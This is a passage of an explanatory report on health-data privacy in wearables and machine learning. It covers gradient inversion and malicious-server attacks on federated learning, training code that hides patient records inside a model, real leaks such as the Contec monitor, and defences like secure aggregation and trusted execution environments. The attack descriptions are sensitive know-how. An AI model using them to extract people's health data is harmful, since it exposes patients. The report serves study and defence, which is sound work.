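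Valadi and colleagues tested five modern image classifiers at their normal resolution, and only one, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture. When they added a second image to the update, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. Three models that locate objects in pictures leaked nothing recognisable during normal training. The researchers conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-optimised image models.

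A failed attack might only mean that the attacker searched badly. To check this, the researchers moved step by step from random noise towards the real image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same size. For the object detectors in normal training, a random step usually reduced the difference between gradients more than a step towards the real image did, so the gradient gave the attacker almost no indication of which way to search.

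For two of the classifiers, the steps did point towards the real image, but the attack still failed. When the researchers started the attack from the real image mixed with random noise, the final image got steadily worse as they increased the noise. They think many different images produce similar gradients in these models, and that a better search would therefore not help.

Small design choices had large effects on leakage. Two versions of ResNet-18, an older network, had the same number of layers and differed mainly in the order of operations within each layer, but only one leaked recognisable images. The other also became vulnerable when the device normalised (rescaled) the network's internal signals using fixed values instead of values calculated from the current batch. These patterns come from a few models, and the researchers tested each setting on only one target.

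### Why small sensor models may be easier to attack

Valadi and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend to other types of data. They also exclude many medical imaging models, which are often small and use low-resolution images, because these resemble the models that leaked. Sweden's privacy regulator had raised concerns about gradient inversion in a hospital pilot, but that project used tables of patient data, not images.

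One of several reasons to expect more leakage from sensor models is that each input contains fewer numbers to recover. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while ten seconds of a single-lead ECG at 250 samples a second contains 2,500. In Valadi and colleagues' tests, the SwinV2-T model resisted the attack at full resolution, but the attack accurately recovered images from a version adapted to 32 by 32 pixels. The adaptation also changed the model's first layer, so image size may not be the only cause.

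Size alone doesn't settle the matter. Image models have millions of parameters, so even a large picture has far fewer unknown values than the gradient has numbers, yet most attacks on these models failed. The design of the model and the way the device trains it matter too, and a wearable could easily meet one or more of the conditions that bring the attack back:

- **Very small batches.** A watch that has recorded only one ECG since its last update has nothing to mix it with.
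- **A fully connected first layer.** Models that work from a short list of measurements, such as the times between heartbeats, often start with one, and the server may then be able to recover the data by division.
- **Fixed normalisation.** A device may keep these values fixed when it adapts a model, because a small batch gives poor estimates of them.
- **Knowledge of similar data.** Valadi and colleagues did not test attackers who learn beforehand what realistic data look like, and they acknowledge that such attacks can be considerably stronger. Public ECG archives would make this easy for heart signals.

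These experiments suggest that an update from a single recording and a simple network can reveal the whole recording, while an update from many recordings and a complex network probably reveals much less of the signal. Most wearables fall between these cases, and a maker would have to test its own model to know where. None of the experiments shows that a server can reconstruct an ECG from a real watch's update.

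### When the server cheats

An honest-but-curious server can only analyze the updates it receives, but a malicious server can also send devices a model designed to make those updates reveal more. Diana and colleagues use such a model to separate the records in a batch. Their method also lets the attacker check whether a reconstruction is correct. This is harder to judge for sensor data than for photographs, because a wrong row of heart rates and step counts may look as plausible as the right one.

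The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each record therefore gets the same score from every neuron, before the bias is added, but each neuron responds only to records whose score passes its own threshold. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from its neighbour's, after some rescaling, leaves only the contribution of records that score between their two thresholds. If there is just one such record, the division from the earlier example recovers it exactly.

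To check that a gap contains only one record, the server divides it further in the next round and compares the results with those from the previous round. The model's parameters change between rounds, so if two records still share the gap, they will be mixed in different proportions and the old result will not fit the new ones. If it does fit, the server has separated the records.

The researchers tested the attack on a fully connected network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in a batch of US census data within 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. It also fully recovered a dataset of house sales. The most relevant test for wearables used motion data from the phones of 30 people, with 561 measurements in each record. Rounding errors in the calculations prevented a full recovery in that test, so the attack works on some sensor data, but less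 completely than on census records.

The attack was weaker when devices trained for several steps before sending an update, as they often do. In tests with 1,024 census records, the server recovered about 260 to 860 after 30 rounds, depending on the batch size and the amount of training. It also accepted some false records, which in most settings made up less than 20% of the total.

These results are consistent with those of Valadi and colleagues, who assumed an honest server and used different models. The attack by Diana and colleagues requires a fully connected first layer, a device that trains on the same records for many rounds, and access to that device's individual update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The device must also accept the altered model without checking it. According to Valadi and colleagues, earlier research showed that devices can detect this kind of tampering.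 A watch would need software to do this, but the company that runs the server usually writes the watch's software too.

### Training code that hides records in a model

A dishonest developer can also deliberately make a model store patient data. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes how. The developer gives a customer, such as a hospital, code to train a model on private data. The developer doesn't see the data during training, and the hospital can even run the code on a computer without a network connection. But the code hides some of the records in the model, and the developer extracts them once the hospital shares or publishes the model.

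The simplest method stores data in the last few binary digits of each parameter, which have almost no effect on the model's predictions. Using eight digits per parameter, a model with 1.5 million parameters, about the size of the ECG model that Knolle and colleagues tested, could store 1.5 megabytes. That is enough for about 300 ten-second, single-lead ECGs, which take up about 5 kilobytes each without compression.

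Another method works even if the supplier can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The code adds meaningless inputs to the training data, with labels that encode the private records. The supplier knows how the code generated those inputs, so it can later submit the same ones and decode the records from the model's answers. If the model has four possible labels, each answer reveals two bits, so a 5-kilobyte ECG would take 20,000 queries. An attacker who has copied the model from an app could make that many without anyone noticing.

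Song and colleagues tested their methods on images and text, not health data. The altered models were about as accurate as ordinary ones, so a hospital that checked only diagnostic AUC would probably not notice the alteration.

More recent defences change the parameters slightly before the model leaves the hospital's control, for example by overwriting their last digits or rounding them. This destroys data hidden in those digits and barely affects the predictions. Compressing a model to fit on a watch can have the same effect by accident. Rounding is much less reliable against the method that uses false labels, because the model has learned those answers in the same way as its real task. To block that method, the hospital has to inspect the training code or write its own.

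## Leaks and disclosures observed in products in use

The best-documented cases involving products on the market include a bedside monitor that sent readings to the wrong address and a headband maker that trained a model on recordings it already held. In these cases, nobody had to reconstruct a recording or send test signals to a model. The evidence comes from security researchers who took a device apart, journalists who questioned companies, and reviewers who read privacy policies. It is good evidence of what a device could send or what a company admits, but much weaker evidence of how many people were affected.

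### A bedside monitor with a public address built in

The Contec CMS8000 is a Chinese-made patient monitor that displays vital signs such as temperature, heartbeat and blood pressure. Hospitals and patients at home use it, and resellers sell it under other names. On 30 January 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of several flaws in it. According to CISA's *Contec Health CMS8000 Patient Monitor (Update A)*, a monitor with default settings sends unencrypted patient data to a fixed public internet address whenever someone connects a patient. CISA's fact sheet *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* (2025) reports this problem in every software version the agency analysed. Citing the fact sheet, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that the address belonged to a university with no apparent connection to the manufacturer or to any hospital.

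Whether the monitor leaks readings depends on how the hospital sets up its network. Bedside monitors usually report to a central computer where staff can watch several patients, so each monitor needs that computer's address. Engineers reserve some address ranges for private networks, and traffic to those addresses does not cross the public internet. Contec set its monitor to send readings to a fixed address outside those ranges. If the hospital gives its central computer that address, as the manual instructs, the readings can stay in the building. Otherwise, the network may send them towards the address's real owner. The monitor also has a second fixed public address, for a server that shares heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen with other hospital systems.

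CISA called part of the software a backdoor because an update function also contacts a fixed address and could install any files stored there. In *Do the CONTEC CMS8000 Patient Monitors Contain a Chinese Backdoor?*, the security company Claroty disagreed. Its researchers bought a monitor, removed its memory chip, read the software and concluded that the cause was most likely bad design. Their main reasons were that Contec and its resellers print the address in their manuals, which would be unusual for a secret channel, and that the researchers could trigger an update only by pressing a button on the monitor while it started up.

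The second reason applies only to updates, since the monitors send patient readings without anyone pressing a button. The first is more persuasive, but it concerns Contec's intentions rather than the risk to patients, because whoever controls the address could collect the data regardless of what Contec intended. Claroty thought the monitors were probably leaking health information at random. When CISA revised its advisory in February 2025, it credited Claroty with finding another flaw but still called the original update function a "backdoor". Both organizations advised hospitals to block the addresses if they couldn't take the monitors off their networks.

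Neither CISA nor Claroty gives a number of patients affected, and it isn't certain that the university received any readings. The monitor sends them over TCP, which transmits content only after the receiver answers, so no readings would have gone out if no machine at the address answered. Claroty found no update server there, but that doesn't rule out another machine having accepted patient data at some point. An attacker on the route between the hospital and the university could also have answered in the university's place.

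Claroty researchers had exploited the insecure design at a conference in 2022, more than two years before the public warning. They impersonated the fixed address, installed their own software on a monitor and took control of it, showing that an attacker could display false vital signs or lock the device for ransom. When the warning came, the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* reported no known incidents, injuries or deaths, and CISA knew of no public exploitation of the flaws.

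In July 2025, the FDA announced a patch from Contec that removes all networking from the affected monitors, so staff can read vital signs only at the bedside. This stops the leak, but it also prevents nurses from monitoring patients from a central desk and doctors from monitoring patients at home. The leak did not involve AI, and running a model on the monitor would not have prevented it, because the same software would still have sent the readings.

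### Brain recordings used to train a model

The Canadian company Interaxon sells Muse, a headband that records brain activity by EEG during sleep and meditation. In November 2026, the magazine *Science* published a year-long investigation into companies that collect such data. *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026), an article for the security company Malwarebytes, recounts that Interaxon had used about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings to train a "brain foundation model" without explicitly telling them. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks, much like the reusable ECG encoders that Wang and colleagues attacked.

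When *Science* questioned Interaxon, its chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that the company should explicitly inform users. Interaxon then changed its privacy policy to disclose that it trains machine-learning models on de-identified data, but it had already trained the model. Bradbury notes that removing the influence of particular people's data from a finished model is extremely difficult, so customers who objected to the new policy could do little about recordings the company had already used.

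The press accounts report 50,000 hours of recordings but not how many people they came from. At eight hours a night, that is 6,250 nights, which could come from 6,250 people who each contributed one night or from about 17 people who wore the headband every night for a year. Each person would probably be far more exposed in the second case, with hundreds of recordings instead of one.

Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* reports that consumer neurotechnology companies have together accumulated tens of millions of hours of EEG, at least 200 times the amount Interaxon used, and that several are using their recordings to develop foundation models. The companies may have trained on only some of the EEG they hold.

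Interaxon removed names and email addresses from Muse customers' EEG recordings before using them to train AI. How much this protects customers depends on who obtains the recordings. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study at Korea University in which EEG recorded at rest identified 17 people with an average accuracy of 88.4%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The article notes that research on clinical EEG doesn't establish the same risk for Muse customers, because Muse has fewer electrodes than the equipment in clinical studies. An outsider would also need a named recording from the same person to identify a customer.

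Muse gives customers reports on their own sleep, so Interaxon presumably links recordings to accounts at some stage. If it keeps those original recordings, anyone with access to both them and the training set could match the two by finding identical rows of numbers, without having to recognise anyone's brain activity. Removing names from the training set would then protect customers from a thief who took only that set, but not from an employee who could open both.

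Brain recordings could reveal a good deal about people if someone identified whose they were. Tech Times UK mentions research linking EEG to personality traits, cognitive abilities, mental health, neurological conditions and past substance use. Nobody has shown that Interaxon's model can detect any of these, or that an outsider can extract customers' data from it. The investigation established only that the company took recordings customers had provided for one purpose and used them for another without asking.

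More seriously, the news outlet Hunterbrook alleges that BrainCo, whose EEG headbands are supposed to help people focus, apparently harvested brain-wave data from schoolchildren and elite athletes while receiving almost a decade of funding from the Chinese government and organisations linked to it. The funding is not evidence that the government received any recordings. If the allegation is right, the wearers include Formula 1 champions and Olympic gold medallists, whose identities would be hard to hide by removing names because they are so few and so famous.

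### Samsung's consent switch

Samsung did ask its customers, but badly. In July 2026, some users of its Samsung Health app found a new switch for consenting to the use of their health data in AI training. Simons (2026), in *Samsung will kill your health data if you don't consent*, lists what it covered:

- body measurements, nutrition, activity and sleep
- medications, including prescriptions and doses
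- medical records, including diagnoses and test results
- menstrual cycles, including related signals such as heart rate

Samsung's explanation also allowed for human review, so people as well as software might read the data.

Samsung Health users who turned off the switch for AI training saw a warning that they could no longer sync health data to their Samsung account and that Samsung would delete their health data unless the law required it to keep them. Read literally, this meant that customers had to contribute to AI training or lose years of records. Users complained, and Samsung clarified the warning within about a day. Android Authority's *Samsung Health won't actually delete your data if you opt out* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Samsung Says Health AI Opt-Out Will Not Delete User Records* both report Samsung's assurance that the warning referred only to a separate copy of the data collected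 for AI development. The website SamMobile tested the switch and found that the app kept its records and continued to sync after a user opted out.

Samsung's app had shown nearly the same warning by January 2025, when a user tried to withdraw an older consent, so the company may have reused it without checking whether it was still true. Samsung promised to improve the text. But an undated Samsung support page lists the AI-training consent among the settings to turn on when the app fails to sync after its 7.0 update. If SamMobile's test is right, syncing doesn't require this consent, and customers who follow the instructions will agree to AI training unnecessarily.

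The clarification answers the complaint about lost records, but it also confirms that Samsung keeps a second archive of health data for its developers, another copy that could leak. Opting out deletes a person's data from that archive, but deletion does not by itself change a model already trained on it. Samsung has not said how many people left the switch on because they believed the first warning. Unlike the owners of Muse headbands, those people knew what the company would do with their data, but it is hard to call their choice free because they thought refusing would erase their medical history.

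### What reviews of privacy policies found

Journalists can investigate only a few companies, so privacy groups and researchers compare many at once by reading their policies. The EFF's July 2026 review covered ten makers that often appear on product review sites and found that, of the ten, only Apple offers end-to-end encryption. The reviewers checked whether each company tells the public and its customers about government requests for data, and whether it can read the data itself. They read the published policies, then emailed each company to confirm their findings. They gave no overall scores.

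| Maker | Publishes reports on government requests | Promises to notify users of requests | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Yes | Yes | Yes, for its Health app |
| Google, including Fitbit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oura | No, but considering it | Yes, since June 2026 | No |
| Whoop | No | Yes | No |
| Suunto | No, but open to it | None found | No |
| Amazfit, Coros, Garmin, Hume, Polar | None found | None found | No |

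Police and prosecutors already use health sensor data. The EFF notes that heart rate and step counts have helped investigators in several cases work out where someone was, and that the surveillance company Penlink calls fitness trackers an "overlooked source" for law enforcement. Only two of the ten makers publish figures, so it is not publicly known how often the others hand over data. Police need no technical skill to request the data, and the company can attach the customer's name to it.

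Some products limit exposure by storing less data online. Apple Watch owners can turn off iCloud for health data and keep it on their phone. A few Garmin and Polar watches work without the cloud, though some of those models can't sync with the phone app unless the owner stores data online. The EFF found no other maker that lets customers keep data only on the device and phone without extra software or a cable.

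A separate study gave 17 makers a privacy risk score, where lower is better. Notebookcheck, a technology site, reports scores from 33 to 60. Google had the best score (33), followed by Apple (35). Oura and Polar scored 38, Garmin 41, Samsung 47, Whoop 50 and Suunto 53. These results differ from the EFF's. Polar had one of the lowest risk scores but met neither of the EFF's standards. Whoop scored worse than Polar, although it promises to tell customers about government requests. Google came first even though it can read its customers' data, and Fitbit, which Google owns, scored ten points worse.

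This is probably because the two reviews measure different things. The best group in the scoring study had clear policies and good user controls, but a company can have both while collecting a lot of data. Encryption limits what the company can do, whatever its policy permits. A wearer worried about police requests or a future policy change therefore learns more from the EFF's second question than from a high rank for clarity.

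Companies that collect brain data do considerably worse. *Science* reviewed 57 of them, and Bradbury reports that only six explicitly ruled out selling users' brain data. The other 51 have left themselves that option, though they don't necessarily use it. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had none, so about a quarter of the companies had no policy covering their customers' recordings.

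More than two-thirds of the 57 companies, at least 39, allowed a new owner to take over the brain data if the company was bought. If none of the 15 companies without a relevant policy is among them, nearly all of the other 42 had such a clause. Customers who trust the present management may still find their recordings held by a business they have never heard of. An earlier audit, *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), came to a similar view of the industry. Tech Times UK reports that 29 of the 30 companies in that audit appeared to have access to their customers' neural data.

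All these reviews rely on companies' publications and replies rather than technical tests, a weakness that CyberInsider's *Apple the only major wearable vendor offering E2EE for health data* points out in the EFF's review. For example, before *Science* questioned Interaxon, a reviewer could have read the company's policy closely without learning that it was training AI on customers' recordings. Contec, by contrast, printed the address openly in its manuals, but it took an analysis of the software and the network to see that patient data might be leaving the hospital.

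### Attacks on models in use

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a membership-inference or model-inversion attack by an outsider on a health product in everyday use. The closest evidence is from researchers. Some have run membership attacks on public chest X-ray models, though not on a product that patients were using. Others have copied thousands of models out of Android apps, but they weren't looking for information about patients.

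The lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because a successful attack would leave little trace. An attacker who has copied a model from an app can query it on their own computer, where the maker keeps no log. Queries to an online model may look like those of any other customer. In federated learning, an honest-but-curious server receives the updates as part of its normal work, so the wearer's device can't detect whether someone later analyses them. Victims are also unlikely to notice. Someone refused insurance can't tell whether the insurer learned of a heart condition from a model, a data broker or a relative.

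A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none occurred if each attack is unlikely to become public. Suppose attackers had carried out 50 such attacks, each with a 1% chance of becoming public. The probability of hearing about none of them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each had a 20% chance, the probability would be about one in 70,000, and hearing of none would be strong evidence that there had been far fewer than 50. The true chance of discovery is unknown, but the case of the Contec monitor suggests that it is low. The monitor's readings travelled unencrypted over networks that hospital staff could inspect, yet the US government issued no warning until years after researchers had demonstrated the design flaw.

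A better reason to think that attacks on health models are rare so far is that a thief usually has easier options. Membership inference takes a lot of preparation to learn one fact about one person, whereas someone who gets into the maker's archive can take everybody's recordings at once, with dates and perhaps names. The table compares the observed routes with the laboratory attacks.

| Route | What it can expose | What the recipient needs |
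|---|---|---|
| Contec monitor's fixed address | Vital signs of patients on badly configured networks; number unknown | Control of the address or of a point on the route to it |
| Interaxon's training on Muse recordings | About 50,000 hours of EEG, to the company itself | Ordinary access at work |
| Samsung's archive for AI training | Activity, medication, medical and cycle data; number of people unknown | Ordinary access at work |
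| Government request to a maker | Whatever the maker can read about a named customer | A legal order, or a maker that agrees to an informal request |
| Matching a recording to a published archive | The rest of that person's record | A named recording and a trained matching model |
| Membership inference | Whether one person's data trained a model | Usually the person's recording, and often similar data for training stand-in models |
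| Gradient inversion | One or more recordings from an update, under favourable conditions | Access to individual updates, usually by running the server |

The first four routes require much less skill than the last three and, except for a request about one customer, can expose far more people at a time. For most wearers today, the maker's archive and the device's network settings are probably a greater danger than an attack on the model. That could change if makers stop collecting recordings. If Interaxon or Samsung had used federated learning, the main targets left would have been the updates and the finished model. Federated learning would not have protected a patient connected to a Contec monitor, however, because the readings went out through a part of the software that had no role in training.

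## Trials of protections that limit who sees the data

Makers can reduce the danger from a central archive by limiting who receives the data. They can adapt each model on the wearer's device, collect model updates through federated learning, use secure aggregation so that the server can read only the total of many updates, or process data inside a trusted execution environment that their own staff can't open. These methods don't limit how much of the data the finished model retains. That requires differential privacy or another method that alters the data or the training.

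### Adapting the model on the device

In *Few-Shot Prototype Head Adaptation for On-Device ECG Personalization on PSoC 6*, Silva, Silva and colleagues (2026) adapted an ECG model to individual patients on a small, cheap chip without sending any data off the device. A fixed encoder turns each heartbeat into an embedding of 32 numbers. The device averages the embeddings of a few of the patient's normal beats and, separately, of a few abnormal ones. It then labels each new beat normal or abnormal, depending on which average is closer to its embedding.

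The researchers measured accuracy by averaging the F1 scores for normal and abnormal beats. The F1 score combines the share of beats of one kind that the model finds with the share of beats it labels as that kind that are correct. Calibrating with ten labelled beats of each kind from a patient the encoder had never seen raised the average from 0.646 to 0.797. Calibration took 0.23 seconds, and classifying a beat took 11 milliseconds.

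However, someone has to label the abnormal beats, and a new user may not have an abnormal beat for months. When the device used only the patient's normal beats, the score rose from 0.649 to 0.699, about a third of the full gain.

This arrangement protects users' data from anyone who attacks or subpoenas the maker, because the maker doesn't have the data. It doesn't protect against someone who gets into the device. The 20 calibration beats are stored there as raw signal, taking up 15.6 kilobytes of memory, and a thief could read them unless the software deletes them after calculating the averages. It also doesn't protect the people whose recordings were used to train the encoder.

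The main drawback of training only on the wearer's own device is that nobody else's model improves. If a watch learns to recognise its wearer's bigeminy, the next person with bigeminy starts from the same poor model. *PULSE* (Campana, Salami and colleagues, 2026) measured what wearers lose when their devices train alone, by comparing local training with a system in which devices that come within Bluetooth range help each other. One device sends the last layers of its model to another, which calculates a gradient on its own wearer's data and sends the gradient back. The first device uses this gradient only if it points in roughly the same direction as its own.

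In simulations with frequent encounters, this raised accuracy at recognising activities from 68% to 82%. It made no difference to accuracy at detecting falls (91%) or stress (95%). With a record of real encounters among 12 people at Cambridge, local training did just as well as the shared kind even for activities, at 87%. That test covered about five days instead of one, so each device had more time to learn from its own wearer. The case for sharing is therefore strongest when the original model suits the wearer badly and the device has had little time to adapt. (All the devices had correct labels for their training data, which a real watch usually wouldn't.)

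Energy is not a serious obstacle. On a ring-sized prototype, a session of local training used 43 millijoules, asking another device for help used 27 millijoules, and giving help typically used 7 millijoules. A 300 mAh watch battery holds about 4,000 joules, enough for more than 90,000 sessions of local training. But the helping device sends a stranger's device a gradient computed from at most 16 of its own wearer's recordings, which is the input a gradient inversion attack needs.

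Many watches can already run models locally. ChannelNews' *Apple Dominates Edge AI Smartwatch Market As Shipments Hit 25% Globally* reports that Apple made about 90% of the smartwatches with on-device AI that shipped in early 2026. Training on the watch is less established. *Know Me by My Pulse* (2025) proposes adjusting about 8% of a pulse model's parameters each night while the watch charges, but its prototype sent the pulse signal to a laptop.

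### Federated learning

In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current model to some of the devices, which train it on their own recordings and return the updated parameters. The server averages these parameters to make the model for the next round. If the devices return only the changes to the parameters, the server still gets the same information, because it has the starting values.

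The usual averaging step, which Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, set out along with its weights, is:

w = Σ (n_k/N) w_k

Here w_k is the set of parameters from device k, n_k is the number of recordings it trained on, and N is the total across all devices. Suppose three watches with 100, 300 and 600 recordings return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

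The server never receives the recordings, but this does not make the finished model any safer from an attacker who queries it. If every device takes a single training step using all its data, the weighted average of the devices' models is exactly the model that the maker would have got by taking the same step on the pooled recordings, so querying it reveals just as much. With several steps per round the two models differ, but averaging does not remove memorised data.

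Elmir, Himeur and Amira (2025), in *Federated Learning with Gramian Angular Fields for Privacy-Preserving ECG Classification*, tested federated learning on real hardware: an office computer as the server, a laptop, and a Raspberry Pi 4 in place of a wearable. The model sorted heartbeats into five types with 95.2% accuracy. Ten training rounds took 89 minutes, and each device sent about 0.6 megabytes per round.

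The trial is weaker evidence about watches than it seems. The Raspberry Pi held only 1% of the training data, about 130 heartbeats, and accuracy was still 94.6% without it. The Pi also draws 5 to 10 watts, so running it for 89 minutes would take at least six times the energy in the watch battery above. The researchers divided the heartbeats at random, so the model was probably tested on beats from the same people it trained on, which makes a test easier.

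Smaller models greatly reduce the overhead. *Towards Family-Grouped Hierarchical Federated Learning on Sub-5KB Models* (Wu, 2026) presents an ECG model with 669 parameters and an update of about 0.65 kilobytes. In simulations its accuracy was 91.9%, but its average F1 score over five types of beat was only 0.48. It detected dangerous ventricular beats fairly well (0.80) and rare types badly. The small model would therefore miss diagnoses in wearers with unusual heartbeats.

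In Wu's system, a hub in each home also averages the family's updates before passing them on, which cuts uploads to the cloud by 77%. By the paper's formulas, however, total traffic rises by 23%, because every update makes an extra hop. Averaging hides each person from the company among at least two relatives, but whoever controls the hub can access each relative's update. A teenager or an abused spouse might be more worried about that person seeing their update than about the company seeing it.

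Weak devices can also be included by sending them only part of the model. Zewe (2026) reports in *Enabling privacy-preserving AI training on everyday devices* that a method from MIT cut memory overhead by 80% and traffic by 69% and finished training 81% faster, with a small loss of accuracy. To avoid waiting for slow devices, the server gives late updates less weight. People with old watches would then have less influence on the model, which matters if their hearts differ from those of people with new watches.

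### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation stops the server from reading individual updates. Suppose devices A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 4, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3.

- A sends 5 + 4 + 2 = 11.
- B sends 7 − 4 + 3 = 6.
- C sends 9 − 2 − 3 = 4.

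The server adds 11, 6 and 4 and gets 21, the true total, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. In a real system, each parameter has its own masks, drawn from about four billion values, and the sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so a masked update looks like random noise.

If C drops out after the masks are agreed, perhaps because its battery dies, the server receives only 11 and 6. Their sum is 17, but the true total for A and B is 12. The extra 5 comes from C's masks, which no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each device splits the key to its masks into pieces and gives them to other devices. If enough of those devices send their pieces to the server, it can rebuild C's masks and subtract them.

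This creates a risk if C's message was merely late, because the server could then remove the masks from it and read the 9. To prevent this, each device also adds a private mask and shares pieces of it with the other devices. For any one device, the others help the server remove either the private mask, if the device finished, or the shared masks, if it dropped out, but never both.

In *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, Rajabi and Toorani (2026) tested such a system on brain recordings. They simulated 10, 40 and 70 hospitals on one computer and trained a model with 60,034 parameters to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. To save work, each hospital shared masks with only 5, 9 or 11 others. The table gives per-round averages for the simplest version, which assumes an honest-but-curious server.

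| Simulated hospitals | Round without secure aggregation | Round with it | Traffic for secure aggregation | Cryptographic work per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63 seconds | 98 seconds | 2.5 MB | 9 milliseconds |
| 40 | 103 seconds | 160 seconds | 10.0 MB | 16 milliseconds |
| 70 | 180 seconds | 279 seconds | 17.7 MB | 19 milliseconds |

A fifth of the hospitals only tested the model, so each one that trained it accounted for about 0.31 megabytes per round. The parameters alone would take up 0.24 megabytes at four bytes each, so the masks and keys added little. Rounds took about 55% longer. The recorded cryptographic work accounts for only a small part of this, and the rest may come from the simulation. With 70 hospitals, an older protocol that pairs every hospital with every other needed about 20 times as much work from the server as sharing masks with only a few neighbours.

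These figures suggest that a phone could handle secure aggregation, but Alhawas and Rassam argue that small devices have too little energy and computing power for heavy cryptography or repeated secure rounds. The EEG trial doesn't resolve this disagreement, because its times of 9 to 19 milliseconds are for a laptop processor. The researchers also didn't deliberately make any hospital drop out. Their protocol abandons a round if more than a tenth of the participants disappear. That limit is probably workable for hospitals but might not be for watches.

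The trial also doesn't show how secure aggregation affects accuracy, because the researchers didn't keep the accuracy figures for training without it. Average accuracy was 79% with 10 hospitals and 59% with 70, but the larger groups had about half as much training data in total. In principle the loss from secure aggregation should be small, because the masks cancel exactly and only the rounding and the cap on the size of each update can change the result.

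Masking hides individual updates. In image experiments in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), up to 70% of the records that a membership attack flagged as training data were in the training set. Masking the updates reduced this to about 50%, the same as guessing. However, the total of the updates and the model it produces remain visible.

In a small group, the total can reveal individual updates. If A and B share their updates of 5 and 7, they can subtract them from the total of 21 and learn that C's update was 9. With only two participants, either one can work out the other's update alone. Colluding neighbours are a danger even in a large group. In the trial with 10 hospitals, any three of a hospital's five neighbours could have helped the server rebuild all of that hospital's masks.

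A server that chooses the participants can arrange such a group by inviting one real watch and filling the other places with fake devices whose updates it already knows. *Lotto* (2024) points out that secure aggregation remains vulnerable when most participants are dishonest, and proposes a secure way to choose participants. Groups of tens or hundreds of participants, such as hospitals, can avoid the problem by having everyone take part in every round, but a maker with millions of watches can't do this.

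A malicious server may not need accomplices to get around secure aggregation. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed that it can do so by sending participants inconsistent models, however many take part. Rajabi and Toorani's stronger versions require the server to prove that it has shown everyone the same keys, and participants to sign to confirm who was included. One version adds an independent notary so that hospitals can check the total, but this roughly doubles the traffic.

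### Trusted execution environments

A maker can process data in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the server, instead of using arithmetic to hide the data from the server. The data arrive encrypted, and only the program inside the environment can decrypt them.

The wearer's device needs a way to check that program before sending any data. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes a design in which the device first downloads three things: the question the company wants to answer, a policy stating which programs may process the data and with what privacy budget, and an attestation report. The hardware signs this report, which contains a fingerprint of the software running in the compartment. The device checks that the policy matches its owner's settings and that the report is genuine. It encrypts and uploads the data only if both checks pass.

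Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is harmless, so somebody outside the company has to read the code. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the company releases the code for audit together with its fingerprint, so anyone can check that the running program is the audited one. A wearer still has to trust the auditors and the maker of the chip.

A trusted execution environment stops a curious employee, or an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system, from reading the data. It may not stop a skilled attacker who can observe the machine closely. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that researchers regularly find side channels in these environments, and they expect more to be found. Their system at Google therefore adds encryption. Devices encrypt their data so that the server can decrypt only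 the total, and the server does the adding inside a trusted execution environment. If the environment leaks, the attacker finds no individual's data in it.

In their system, a phone sends a single message, and small committees of other phones later help unlock the total. Google's earlier forms of secure aggregation had limited use because they needed phones to stay online through several exchanges.

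In either case, the server does most of the work and the device does little. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), trusted execution environments require less work from each device than cryptographic aggregation and can add complex noise more easily. Slides from Google, published by USENIX, describe speed and memory as significant obstacles for models with more than 20 billion parameters, but a model for a watch is thousands of times smaller.

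Phone makers have used these methods at scale, mostly on data that doesn't come from health sensors. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, cite production systems at Google, Apple and Meta and say that federated learning has reached millions of devices. InfoQ (2025) reports that Google uses trusted execution environments to find new words in over 900 languages for its Android keyboard, and that the relevant server software is open to inspection. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova announced that Android would use their combined system to measure how well its on-device safety warnings work. These deployments show that the methods work on ordinary phones, but not how much accuracy a heart monitor would gain or lose. The EEG trial used health data, but its hospitals were simulated.

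### A defence that devices run together

The server and the other participants see the model change from round to round, so they can attack it with more information than an ordinary customer has. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that some of the devices form a coalition against membership inference. In each round, every member trains on only some categories of its data, so it uses each record less often. Members later bring back the records that help accuracy most, and try to keep the model from becoming too confident about them. They also add noise to their updates that cancels out across the coalition, much as masks do.

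The researchers tested this only on three collections of small everyday images, mostly with ten participants. On one of them, seven attacks averaged an AUC of 0.77 without any defence. With a coalition of two, the paper reports an average of 0.52, though the seven results it lists average 0.54. The model's accuracy fell by about one percentage point from 46%.

This probably would not carry over to heart recordings. The main tests gave every participant a similar mix of categories, whereas a wearer with persistent atrial fibrillation may have recordings of little else. The wearer's watch would have almost nothing to train on in any round that assigned it other rhythms. The coalition's members must also be honest, which is easier to arrange among hospitals under one management than among strangers.

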